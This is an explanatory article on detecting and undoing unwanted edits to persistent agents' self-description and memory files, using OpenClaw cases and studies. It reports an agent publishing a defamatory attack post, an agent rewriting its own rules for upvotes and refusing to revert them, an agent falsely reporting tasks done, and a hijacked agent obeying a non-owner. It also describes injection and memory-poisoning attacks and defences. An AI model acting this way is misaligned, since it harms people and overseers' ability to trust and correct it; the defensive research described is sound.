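# Detecting Unwanted Changes to an AI Agent's Self-Description

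## What an agent's self-description is and how it changes

A persistent agent is an AI agent that carries files or memory from one session to the next. Some persistent agents also have a self-description, a text they load every session that states their character, their values and the rules they should follow. Some can rewrite that text themselves. An agent's owner is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. If the owner reads the self-description in January, the agent may be following different instructions by March, and nothing requires the owner to check in between. To catch bad changes early, people have borrowed methods from version control, security monitoring and language model testing. They disagree about whether to monitor the file or the agent's behaviour.

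Most language-model agents do not raise this problem, because they carry nothing from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets. The paper calls an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state from earlier sessions. Such an agent need not run around the clock, so a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks qualifies. A clean prompt and authorised tool calls are more or less enough to establish that an agent that resets can be trusted, but with a persistent agent someone also has to check the files it keeps between sessions.

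### One session from start to finish

OpenClaw is an open-source program that an owner installs on a computer and talks to through WhatsApp, Telegram or similar apps. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) calls it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026 and cites a count of over 220,000 instances. A commercial model such as Claude or Gemini does the reasoning. OpenClaw gives that model tools (email, payments, the file system) and a folder of plain text files. The agent can read, edit and extend any of these files, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page explains what each file is for, and the default instructions about editing them come from the starter files, chiefly the *AGENTS.md template*.

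| File | What it holds | Default instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | Update it, and tell the user |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules | Update it after learning a lesson |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, as directives | Review and update without asking |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Edit freely in private sessions with the owner |
| Daily notes | A raw log of each day | Write down decisions and context |

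When a session opens, OpenClaw assembles a prompt that includes the text of SOUL.md and most of the other files, so the model sees the self-description before the owner's first message without having to open a file. During the session, the model can answer messages, send email, run programs and write to the folder that holds these files. If it adds a line to SOUL.md, that line appears in the next session's prompt with the same standing as the lines the owner wrote, and the model does not remember adding it. Wang and colleagues treat this loop as the source of both the agent's usefulness and its weakness, because personalisation depends on the agent being able to write things that it will obey in later sessions.

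The text on disk can also differ from the text the model receives. OpenClaw truncates long files when it inserts them, by default at 20,000 characters. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt* page, a hook (a small program that runs at a set point) can replace SOUL.md with another persona before the text reaches the model. Sub-agents, which a main agent starts for side jobs, receive AGENTS.md but not SOUL.md. A check of the saved file alone could therefore pass text that the model never received, or received only in part.

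New agents begin with a stock SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is about a page long and mostly covers manner, with instructions to have opinions, skip the filler, and keep private things out of shared spaces. Near the end, the line "This file is yours to evolve" gives the agent standing permission to rewrite the file. Another line begins "If you change this file, tell the user" and explains that the file is the agent's soul and the user should know.

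That request is a sentence in a prompt, and nothing in the template enforces it. Whether the owner hears of a change depends on the model following the sentence and the owner reading the message. An edit can also delete the sentence itself. OpenClaw likewise calls the safety text in its prompts advisory, meaning that it guides the model but does not enforce anything. The AGENTS.md template has no matching request, so an agent on default settings may rewrite its own operating rules without any instruction to mention it.

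Other designs give the agent less freedom to change its self-description. In Hermes Agent, a comparable system, the owner writes SOUL.md and the agent writes only the memory files. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, content never passes between the two. Hermes also reads its files only when a session starts, so an edit made mid-conversation doesn't affect the self-description in use until the next session. This removes one way for the self-description to change, though the memory can still grow.

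### Text, memory, weights and conduct

Memory here means the agent's stored notes on facts, events and preferences. OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, for example, describes a scheduled background job called "dreaming", on by default, that distils daily notes into MEMORY.md. A self-description should be fairly stable, but memory is supposed to change all the time, so an alert on every memory change would go off almost constantly.

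The model's weights, the numbers set by training, also carry values. *What Makes an AI, Itself?*, an essay on the website SOUL.md signed by an AI agent named Clawd, describes how researchers found in December 2025 that Claude could partly reconstruct a document Anthropic had used in training it. The researchers called it the soul document. The model had absorbed it in training rather than reading it in a prompt. A SOUL.md file adds a second layer on top of whatever the model learned in training, and the owner can edit only the file with a text editor.

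*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) orders these layers by how fast they change and how easily a person can inspect them. The self-description changes fastest, but anyone can read it, compare two versions and restore the old one. Memory is harder to inspect, and weights are the hardest. A reviewer can read every note in memory and still not know how much the model will rely on it. Tallam's numbers for the layers are illustrative guesses, but the ordering seems right.

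An agent's behavior depends on all of these at once, so a change in one may not show in another. An added instruction to be reckless may have no effect because the model's training outweighs it. Behavior can also stay changed after the self-description is restored, as Tallam found in a small experiment. The agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, started with a careful, uncertainty-aware self-description. Tallam replaced it with a terse, decisive one, let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then put the original text back. A second model scored the agent's answers to five ambiguous work problems, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. The score for the decisive style was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the edited text, and 5.4 after the original was restored, so about two-thirds of the shift remained.

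The study covered only five problems and one model family, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. The memories also recorded what users had asked for, so part of the remaining effect is arguably what memory is meant to produce. Still, the study shows that an agent's conduct can differ from what its file describes, and that comparing the file with its original would have shown no change.

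### Four routes to change

*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) lists who can write to files like these: a person, an agent at a person's request, an agent unprompted, or some other process with enough privileges. To detect changes, it helps to sort them by where they began and to add a case in which nobody writes anything.

**The owner can edit the self-description** in a text editor or through the agent. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt that owners can paste in to have the agent rewrite its own file. One instruction in the prompt is to delete every rule that sounds corporate. The owner requests the rewrite, but the agent decides which rules sound corporate, and it might well delete a dull sentence about confirming payments.

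**The agent edits on its own.** The default template permits this, and the edits can have unexpected prompts. *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026), a case report from M-CARE, draws on an agent's audit of changes to its own SOUL.md. The agent, called Hazel_OC, attributed 11 of the 23 edits over four weeks to upvotes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and only 4 to its human partner's requests.

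**Outside content leads the agent to edit.** An agent reads emails, web pages and messages from strangers. Any of these can contain a sentence that the model mistakes for an instruction or a fact worth keeping, and writes into its files. The next session loads that sentence as one of the agent's own rules, and the model no longer sees where it came from. Wang and colleagues tested this sequence on a live OpenClaw agent by planting text in one session and triggering the harmful action in another. Altered identity files made the harmful action much more likely with all four models they tried. Because the agent makes these edits itself, a record of who made each edit would not distinguish a planted sentence from the agent's own idea.

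**An agent's conduct can change while the text stays the same.** The most obvious cause is a new model running with the same files. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude with its identity file, memory and task history intact. They state that this does not establish that the agent behaved the same before and after. They also warn that a fresh session, when asked who it is, may give the name of the model or the host machine instead of the identity in the file. Accumulated memory can also change conduct, as in Tallam's experiment.

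A file that has been live for a while changes by a mix of these routes, and nobody may be able to tell afterwards which route produced which change. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the anonymous operator of an agent that published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, did not know when two lines of the agent's SOUL.md had appeared or changed. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another personal-agent framework, gives the example of an agent named "code-reviewer" whose SOUL.md has drifted towards that of a general assistant. Other software keeps sending it code to review because the name still matches. The framework's developers write that they have no mechanism for detecting such drift.

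### Which changes are unwanted

An unwanted change is one that the owner did not ask for and would reject on seeing it. Suppose an agent, without approval, adds a line telling itself to answer in Spanish whenever the owner writes in Spanish. Most owners would keep that line, but they would remove one telling the agent not to ask for confirmation before deleting files. A program that compares two versions of the file finds one new line in either case.

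How a change came about does not determine whether it is unwanted. Many of an agent's own edits are improvements, and an edit that the owner requested can do something unwanted, as when deleting "corporate" rules removes a safeguard. Owners also differ, so if an agent grows more opinionated because its posts did well, one owner might be delighted and another appalled. Software can detect a change by itself, but whether the change is unwanted depends on what a particular person would think of it. Every detection method therefore has to estimate that person's judgement or include a step that asks them.

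### The vocabulary of detection

A false positive is an alarm over a change that the owner would accept. A false negative is an unwanted change that raises no alarm. The base rate is the share of all changes that are unwanted. Detection delay is the time or number of edits between an unwanted change and the alarm.

If an agent edits its self-description 200 times in a year and its owner would reject 2 of those edits, the base rate of bad edits is 1 in 100. A checker catches one bad edit and misses the other, which is a false negative. It also flags 10 of the 198 acceptable edits, a false positive rate of about 5 per cent. Even at that rate, ten of the owner's eleven alarms are false. If the bad edit it caught was number 40 and the alarm came after number 55, the detection delay was 15 edits, and the agent was using the bad text throughout. If the agent's conduct changes but its self-description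 doesn't, there are no edits to count, so the delay has to be measured in days or sessions.

Leshin and colleagues think that in real deployments, bad changes are rare and arrive in a steady stream of routine ones. They give no count, and the share of changes that are bad surely varies a great deal between an agent that only its owner talks to and one that reads strangers' posts all day. The rarer bad changes are, the larger the share of alarms that will be false, even if the checker is just as accurate.

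### Waiting for damage or looking for change

An owner who has no detection in place still finds out about some unwanted changes, but only when the harm surfaces, for example through a rude email, a missing file or a complaint. Detecting changes earlier means inspecting the file or the agent on a schedule, or at every edit, before anything has visibly gone wrong. This takes effort even when nothing is wrong, and it produces false positives that waiting for harm would avoid.

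There are five main ways to detect changes to an agent's self-description. Version history keeps every saved version of the file, so the owner can read a diff (the lines that differ between two versions) and perform a rollback, which restores an earlier version. Baseline comparison checks the current file against the version the owner approved and raises an alarm if they differ. Embedding distance uses a model to turn each version into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and measures how far apart the two vectors are. A judge is a language model that reads a change and rates or classifies it, much as a human reviewer would. Behavioural testing repeatedly gives the agent the same questions or tasks, known as probes, and compares its responses, so it can detect a shift after a model swap that changed no files.

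## Self-descriptions that changed before anyone looked

Most of what is publicly known about self-descriptions changing unnoticed comes from a few cases in February and March 2026, soon after OpenClaw became popular. The evidence is uneven and includes an anonymous operator's recollections, an agent's posts about itself, and the logs of an experiment.

### MJ Rathbun

MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent that looked for bugs in scientific software and submitted fixes. On 11 February 2026 it published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. Shambaugh had closed the agent's proposed code change under a project policy requiring every contribution to involve a person who understands the code. The agent called this prejudice. According to Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, it also speculated about his insecurities and presented invented details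 as fact.

Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, writing on The Shamblog that "we need to see the history of its SOUL.md document". Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and shared the file's text but not its history. The operator could not say when two of the rules, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added. This is easy to believe given the rest of the operator's account. Most messages to the agent were five or ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also switched between models from several companies, so more than one model may have edited the file.

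Under "Don't stand down", the agent should push back if humans or AI try to bully it, and under "Champion Free Speech", it should support the US First Amendment. Neither rule calls for an attack on anyone. The opening line describes the agent as "a scientific programming God". Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the tricks that people usually need to make a model misbehave. An owner skimming it could well have approved every line.

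On The Shamblog, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the post on its own, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a person was posing as an agent. Activity records support the first possibility. The agent worked on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the post appeared eight hours in. The research and writing also went faster than a person could have managed by hand. But the operator could have sent a message at any point, the only logs cover public activity on GitHub, and nobody can verify an anonymous account. The odds are the judgement of one person, the target of the attack, though Shambaugh lays out the evidence for each possibility.

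If the agent acted alone, someone or something still wrote the rules it acted on. Shambaugh gives no separate odds for this. Several facts fit self-editing:

- The file still had the stock line inviting the agent to rewrite it.
- Many of the rules read like typical AI prose.
- The operator reported doing very little steering.
- The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and could have absorbed ideas there.

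On the other hand, the errors in "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look like human mistakes, and an operator facing public anger has a reason to play down their own part.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The rules would also read like AI prose if the operator had asked the agent to rewrite them, and OpenClaw's personality guide includes a prompt for that. Shambaugh also counts the file's instruction to tell the user about any changes as evidence against self-editing, but nothing makes the agent follow it.

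Punctuation is another clue to where the text came from. Shambaugh notes that the operator's post has curly apostrophes, which word processors produce, while the agent's posts have straight ones. In the SOUL.md text on The Shamblog, only the "Don't stand down" rule has curly apostrophes. That rule probably came from a different source than the rest, perhaps from the operator, although an agent can also paste in text it has found elsewhere.

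Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines, the agent added others, and the operator monitored the result only loosely. A dated history of the file would have resolved much of this uncertainty. Showing that the two rules caused the attack would still have required rerunning the same agent without them.

### Hazel_OC's two audits

Hazel_OC, the Moltbook agent that linked many of its edits to upvotes, had a file history to examine. It reported two audits of its own SOUL.md, but the details come from second-hand accounts.

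Live in the Future's *One AI Agent Rewrote Its Own Personality 12 Times in a Month* describes an agent that began hashing its configuration files at the start of every session. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a different code means the file has changed. The agent counted 14 edits in 30 days, 2 by its human and 12 by itself. It also reported finding a behavioural rule that it did not remember writing, though such forgetting is normal for this kind of agent. The article treats the 12 edits as unauthorised, a rate of one every two and a half days, but the agent had standing permission for all of them if it was running on OpenClaw's stock template.

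The other audit, which M-CARE wrote up on 10 March 2026, covers 23 edits made over four weeks. The agent attributed 11 of them (48 per cent) to upvotes, 5 (22 per cent) to security incidents, 4 (17 per cent) to requests from its human, Ricky, and 3 (13 per cent) to its own reflection. M-CARE traces four versions of what it treats as a single instruction.

| Week | Wording | Reason, by the agent's account |
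|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Be helpful and accurate." | Starting text |
| 2 | "Have opinions. You are allowed to disagree." | An opinionated post scored three times the average |
| 3 | "Be genuinely helpful, not performatively helpful", and skip "Great question!" | A rant against flattery went viral |
| 4 | Speak in a gentle, cute and natural style (written in Chinese) | Bilingual posts drew 40 per cent more comments |

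Hardly anyone would object to any one of these steps, but by the second week the word "accurate" was gone, and by the fourth the instruction was only about tone. The agent declined to reverse the edits, arguing that the original wording would make it less interesting and less effective. It proposed tagging future edits with their cause. M-CARE does not record what Ricky thought of the changes, so we cannot tell whether they were unwanted.

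The history may be partly wrong. The wording from weeks 2 and 3 closely resembles OpenClaw's stock SOUL.md, which includes instructions to have opinions and skip filler. An agent that started with the stock file would have had those rules before any of its posts went viral. The four versions also have so little in common that they may be separate lines rather than three rewrites of one line.

M-CARE considers this audit unusually solid because it rests on diffs, which are an objective record of what changed and when. The percentages, however, are about why the agent made each edit, which it could judge only from its notes and the timing. The agent admitted that it could no longer tell which of its traits it had chosen and which its audience had put there.

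The two audits also disagree on the count. Thirty days and four weeks are nearly the same length of time, yet one audit found 14 edits and the other 23. They may cover different periods or count edits differently, and neither account gives start and end dates. The human did not request 12 of the 14 edits (86 per cent) in one audit and 19 of the 23 (83 per cent) in the other. These shares are similar, but both come from the same agent, so their agreement is weak evidence.

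Other reports about Hazel_OC give more reason for caution. In an earlier report on the agent, *Substrate-Independent Identity and Self-Organized Core Layering* (2026), M-CARE could not determine whether the agent, its human or the platform had designed the memory system that the agent described. According to *The 83% Question* (2026), Hazel_OC also reported that a model with no persona or memory had reproduced 83 per cent of Hazel_OC's top 50 posts. If that is right, the underlying model may be able to write a convincing story of gradual personality change even if the edits never happened.

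A ChatBotKit log of another agent's Moltbook activity is independent evidence that one of the original posts existed. It lists a Hazel_OC post titled "I git-diffed my SOUL.md across 23 edits...", with 439 upvotes. This confirms the title, but not that the 23 edits were made.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

An agent may not have written these posts unaided. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) explains that a person with an API key (a code that lets a program use Moltbook) could post as any registered agent. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

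Li tried to distinguish agents posting on a schedule from agents prompted by people. OpenClaw agents wake at set intervals to check Moltbook, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. For each author, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 26.5 per cent had a ratio below 0.5, which suggests an agent on its own schedule, and 36.8 per cent had a ratio above 1.0, which suggests human prompting. Li also traced six viral phenomena on the site, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

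Li checked the method against an outage of about 44 hours, after which people had to reconnect their Moltbook agents by hand. Among the authors who posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This supports the link between irregular posting and human involvement, but it doesn't show who wrote any particular post. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in Fortune (2026), thought the site probably held human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics that a person had chosen. Li's paper dates from early February, before the 23-edit audit, so it gives a general reason for doubt but doesn't assess Hazel_OC.

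Li also found that four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments on Moltbook. This matters even if Hazel_OC's report is accurate, because if an agent rewrites its self-description to suit the response it gets on the site, whoever runs accounts like those can influence the file without having access to it.

### Ash's memory before and after a takeover

An experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) produced better records. It gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, command-line access and access to Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them misbehave. In one test, a researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash got it to change its name, overwrite its workspace files and hand over administrative access.

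*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a page on the website of the Agents of Chaos study, documents three snapshots of Ash's MEMORY.md. The earliest dates from 4 February, a week before the takeover. The other two come from the takeover session on 11 February, ten minutes apart. In the later one, the agent still has its new name, Amber, and the attacker still controls the memory. Ash got its old name back in a separate session, but the logs contain no overwrite of MEMORY.md there. Somebody may have repaired the file without the change being logged, or the agent may have gone back to calling itself Ash while its memory file still contained the name Amber.

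The snapshots cover memory but not the self-description, although Shapira and colleagues report that the attack also reached the file defining the agent's character. The snapshots also show how much writing an owner would have to sort through. Over 22 days, Ash and two other agents made 707 edits to their text files, or about 11 per agent per day. Many were essays and daily logs, but 71 were writes to MEMORY.md. The researchers could pick out the takeover because they knew when it happened.

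Of the records discussed here, these deserve the most trust, because they come from session logs and the researchers published transcripts that others can check. According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), the website that accompanies the paper, a researcher directed Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to build the site from the logs, so its presentation is a step removed from them.

The study also gives a reason to distrust agents' accounts of their own files. In several tests, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. Ash, under pressure to erase a researcher's details, said "the record is gone". It had removed the details from its memory files, but they were still in the conversation it was working from. Hazel_OC's audits are also an agent's reports about its own files, and no transcripts are available to check them against.

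In another test, Ash's rules changed while its files stayed the same. Its memory file linked to rules in an online document that someone other than Ash's owner could edit. After that person added new rules, Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the chat server. Comparing the memory file before and after would not have revealed the change, because the link was the same.

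### What the cases leave open

None of these accounts mentions anyone whose job was to check the files. MJ Rathbun's operator followed the agent's work through its blog, and Hazel_OC checked itself. Each edit in those two cases was small enough that it would probably have passed a quick look, but in Ash's case, a new name and a wholesale rewrite would have alarmed any owner who saw them.

The cases can't show how common unwanted change is, because they became public when an agent insulted somebody, a post was popular, or researchers were trying to cause problems. Owners who check their agents' files and find nothing wrong have little reason to write about it. An estimate would require file histories from a sample of ordinary agents and each owner's verdict on each edit. Ricky's verdict on the 23 edits that Hazel_OC reported is unknown.

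## The case for version history and rollback

One response to cases like these is to let the agent edit its self-description freely, keep every version, and restore an old one when something goes wrong.

Saving every version takes very little storage. If an agent edited its file 200 times in a year and the owner stored a complete 20,000-character copy each time, the copies would take up about four megabytes. Unlike a review step, saving versions doesn't delay the agent's edits. By Hazel_OC's own count, security incidents or its human's requests prompted 9 of its 23 edits, and M-CARE points out that a review step would have delayed those along with the edits made for upvotes.

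A version history also raises no false alarms, but only because it doesn't alert the owner to edits, so the owner learns of a bad edit only from its effects. Those effects do help the owner judge the edit, and a reviewer who checks edits as they arrive has to judge without them. For example, "Don't stand down" looked harmless in MJ Rathbun's file until the agent attacked somebody.

### How a version history works

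Git, the program that most software developers use to track changes to code, works equally well on a folder of text files. When an agent or a script makes a commit, Git saves a snapshot of the folder's tracked files along with the author's name, the time and a short message. It computes a hash from all of this and the previous commit's hash. Anyone with the repository (the files and their history) can list the commits, read the diff between any two, and restore an old SOUL.md. The restored text normally goes in as a new commit, so the bad version stays in the history as evidence.

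Including the previous entry's hash in each new entry makes the history hard to alter without detection. SafeClaw's *How to Audit AI Agent Actions*, a vendor's guide, explains that if someone rewrites the first entry in a log, its hash no longer matches the one included in the second. Anyone who recalculates the hashes from the start will find the mismatch. ClawKit's *openclaw-ledger* describes a community add-on that keeps this kind of log for an OpenClaw workspace.

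The resulting log is not tamper-proof, although SafeClaw calls it that. Someone who controls the whole log can alter the first entry and recompute every later hash, and the forged chain will pass the check. The owner can detect the forgery only by comparing the log with a copy of one of the original later hashes, stored elsewhere. An agent that can run commands on the machine holding its own history could forge the log this way, as could an attacker directing it, so the owner needs a second copy that the agent can add to but not overwrite. Someone who controls the history can also falsify its dates. Tallam recorded the decision rule for one experiment in a private Git repository two days before running the experiment, but conceded that the timestamp was only the author's assertion, since no neutral registry had received the hash beforehand.

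A diff shows what changed but not why. Hazel_OC proposed labelling each future edit with its date and cause, using tags such as "karma", "security" and "self". According to M-CARE, this would make drift visible but would not prevent it. An owner who sees "karma" on half the recent edits can tell that something is wrong without reading them all.

ClawHub's *Agent Provenance*, an add-on for OpenClaw, instead tags each change by who directed it. Its commit messages begin with a label such as "human-directed" or "agent-autonomous", and separate labels mark scheduled jobs. Owners can verify these labels more easily than tags for motive, because they know what they asked for and can check a log to see whether a scheduled job was running. Tags for motive depend entirely on what the agent reports. Neither kind of tag helps much against planted text, because an agent that mistakes a stranger's sentence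 for its owner's instruction will label the edit "human-directed".

The owner also has to decide how much to restore. ClawSouls' open-source tool saves checkpoints of an agent's identity and memory files together. The owner can then restore everything, SOUL.md alone, or the identity files while keeping the newer memories.

Finding the right checkpoint may take some work. ClawSouls compares its tool to Git's bisect command, which finds the commit that introduced a fault by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the fault, and so on. Five tests would be enough for a history of 23 edits. However, an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so the owner would probably have to repeat each test several times to get a clear answer.

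### What current platforms keep

Letta, a company whose agents store their identity and memory as text files, comes closest to the full design. According to Letta's *MemFS*, every memory edit becomes a Git commit, and the identity file sits in the same repository as the agent's notes on its user and projects. An owner can therefore see what the agent was learning around the time its identity changed. A background process reviews past conversations and writes commit messages that Letta describes as informative. Letta hosts the repository for cloud agents, but owners who run an agent only on their own machine have to back up the repository themselves.

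OpenClaw leaves more to the owner. If Git is installed, a new workspace automatically becomes a repository, but Git is optional, and when commits happen depends on the owner's instructions. If an edit is overwritten before anyone commits it, it will be missing from the history. Configuration, credentials and session transcripts are stored outside the workspace, and OpenClaw advises against adding them to the repository.

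OpenClaw's *Backups* describes a separate system that can archive everything, once a day by default. A line that the agent added in the morning and removed in the evening would not appear in any archive. The suggested retention settings keep seven daily, four weekly and twelve monthly archives, so an owner investigating something from four months ago would have one version per month to compare. OpenClaw can also back up to Git on a schedule, but this covers the agent's databases, not the folder that holds SOUL.md. Restoring is deliberately slow, because the archive unpacks into an empty directory and the owner has to stop the program and move the files into place by hand.

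OpenClaw's checks on these archives are also weaker for self-description files. According to OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*, the program checks database snapshots against hashes, but its check of a whole archive does not do this for ordinary files, and SOUL.md is an ordinary file. The activity log does not make up for this, because OpenClaw's *Audit history* says it records which agent ran and what tool actions it took, but no filenames or contents. An owner could learn that a run wrote to a file, but not that the file was SOUL.md.

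Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, automatically saves a version at every change, so neither the agent nor the owner has to do it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that these versions are immutable and that each one records the session that wrote it, so the agent cannot mislabel its source. The owner can attach a store of documents as read-only, which would suit a self-description that the agent has no reason to edit. By default, though, the agent can write to any store, and Anthropic warns that injected text could be saved there and treated as trusted memory in later sessions.

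These records have limits. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that developers can redact content from the history, as they may need to if an agent has saved a password. i-SCOOP, a business-technology site, reports that Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. It adds that there is no dedicated restore command, so the developer fetches the old text and writes it back as a new version.

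ChatGPT users get less control. OpenAI says that its controls for saved memories can include version history, depending on the plan and platform. Its newer memory system instead keeps a summary of the user, which it continually updates. In the forum post *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user asked for version history and a way to pin exact entries so that the system cannot reword them. This is only one complaint, but a history would be useful for text that software continually rewrites.

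### Whether restoring the file restores the agent

Rollback assumes that an agent with its old file back will behave as it used to. Tallam's framework, layered mutability, gives a reason to doubt this. It treats an agent as five layers: the model's original training, its later training in how to behave, its self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. Each layer gets four scores between 0 and 1, for how often it changes (m), how strongly it affects what comes after it (c), how reversible it is (r) and how observable it is (o). Tallam combines these into a "governance load", a rough measure of how hard the layer is to keep under control:

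load = m × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Tallam's illustrative scores give about 0.02 for the self-description (1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05) and about 0.61 for memory (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60). The size of the gap means little, but the formula shows why a self-description looks easy to govern. The owner can restore it almost perfectly however often it changes, so the term (1 − r) is close to zero.

Changes to one layer can spread to another. While an edited self-description is in use, it affects what the agent does and which memories it saves, and those memories remain after the text is restored. Tallam calls this a ratchet and concludes that "governance latency is itself a risk factor", meaning that the longer an owner takes to respond, the less a rollback of the file will undo.

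Tallam tested this by replacing an agent's careful self-description with a decisive one and then restoring the careful one. The experiment used four set-ups of the same agent, two of which also included memories the agent had stored while running under the decisive description. The five questions covered a suspicious payment, an urgent security patch, a possible data leak, a vague contract clause and a barely tested fix. A larger model, gpt-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five scales. The table gives the averages.

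| | Control | Edit only | Edit and memory | File restored, memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited trait (short, decisive style) | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Preference for immediate action | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Awareness of uncertainty | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Match with the current self-description | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam measures how much of the shift remained by dividing the shift after the rollback by the shift before it. For the edited trait, this is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The ratio is 0 if the rollback worked completely and 1 if it did nothing. Tallam reports it only for this trait, but the same calculation gives 0.65 for the preference for action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, where restoring the file hardly helped. The bottom row is worrying in a different way, because the agent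 now had the approved text but no longer behaved much as it described.

The experiment can't show how much of the remaining shift was due to the edit, because the five messages behind the memories also contained requests for speed. One told the agent that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response". No set-up gave those messages to an agent that had its original self-description all along. The edit would account for all of the remaining shift if such an agent had scored 2.0 on the edited trait, none of it if the score had been 5.4, and part of it if the score had been in between.

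With only five questions, changing one score by a point moves the average by 0.2. The model that scored the answers also came from the same family as the one that wrote them.

Tallam ran a second experiment to deal with some of these problems. It used two models from different companies, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten questions and three runs of each. Instead of using a judge, Tallam measured how far each answer was from the control answer, including by embedding distance. The embedding-distance ratios were 0.78 and 0.80, which look like stronger support, but the memory in this experiment was a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers. The researchers had written these in advance and used the same set regardless of the self-description, so nothing from the edited period seems to have carried over into the restored agent. Its answers probably differed from the control's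 because the prompt now contained 50 extra items. Tallam acknowledges that this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The plan for a larger follow-up includes a set-up that restores the self-description and also clears the memory. Tallam notes that the model then receives the same input as in the control, so any remaining difference can only be random variation between runs. An owner can therefore recover the old agent by restoring everything the model reads, provided that the same model is still available. ClawSouls' tool has an option to restore identity while keeping memories, the approach Tallam found inadequate, but restoring the whole checkpoint avoids the problem.

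### Restoring or repairing the memory

A full rollback also discards whatever the agent has learned since the restored version. The agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment each wrote to their long-term memory about once a day, so going back two weeks would discard around 15 updates per agent. Some of those might record a new address or a decision to cancel a project. An agent that has forgotten such things can also do damage, so owners have a reason to remove only the bad memories.

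Some methods for this already exist. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested one on agents attacked with MINJA, in which a user's ordinary-looking messages lead an agent to store harmful records. In a question-answering test, the planted records made the agent choose wrong answers whenever a question contained the word "food". In a shopping test, they steered anyone looking for a toothbrush towards one brand.

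MemAudit starts with a harmful answer that somebody has already noticed. It removes the memories the agent used one at a time, rerunning the question each time to check whether the harm goes away. It also looks for memories that contradict others on similar subjects. It then combines the scores from both checks and deletes the highest-ranked memories.

With GPT-4o as the model, the attack's success rate fell from 70 per cent to 0 on the questions and from 83.3 per cent to 0 in the shop. Deleting the same number of memories at random left the rates at 74 and 87.3 per cent, so MemAudit was finding the right ones. The results depended heavily on the balance between the two scores. Tan and colleagues gave the rerun score a weight of 0.6. At 0.4 and 0.8, the attack on the questions still worked 34 and 29 per cent of the time. They compared the weights on the same tasks that produced the main results,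 so an owner with a different agent may not reach zero.

The method also fails abruptly as the share of bad memories grows. GPT-4o recovered fully when a fifth of the memories in the question test were harmful. When a quarter were harmful, the attack still succeeded 60 per cent of the time after the repair, and when half were harmful, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time. By then the bad memories support one another, so removing one makes little difference and none of them looks out of place. Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back or cleaning the whole memory in such cases.

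Even when it works, this kind of repair can delete useful memories along with the harmful ones. Tan and colleagues measured success only on tasks that the attack targeted, so their results don't show how the deletions affected other tasks. And because MemAudit needs a harmful event before it can start, it can't help an owner discover the problem sooner.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gradually makes an agent less likely to retrieve suspect memories, without deleting them or waiting for them to cause harm. The method adds a little random noise to the vector that represents each memory and marks the memory as suspect if it responds abnormally. A memory marked by mistake can regain its retrieval weight. On a medical-records agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, the success rate of MINJA attacks fell from 90.7 to 1.6 per cent, while accuracy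 on normal tasks rose from 69.5 to 77.0 per cent. The method did less well on general-knowledge questions, where 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded with the same model.

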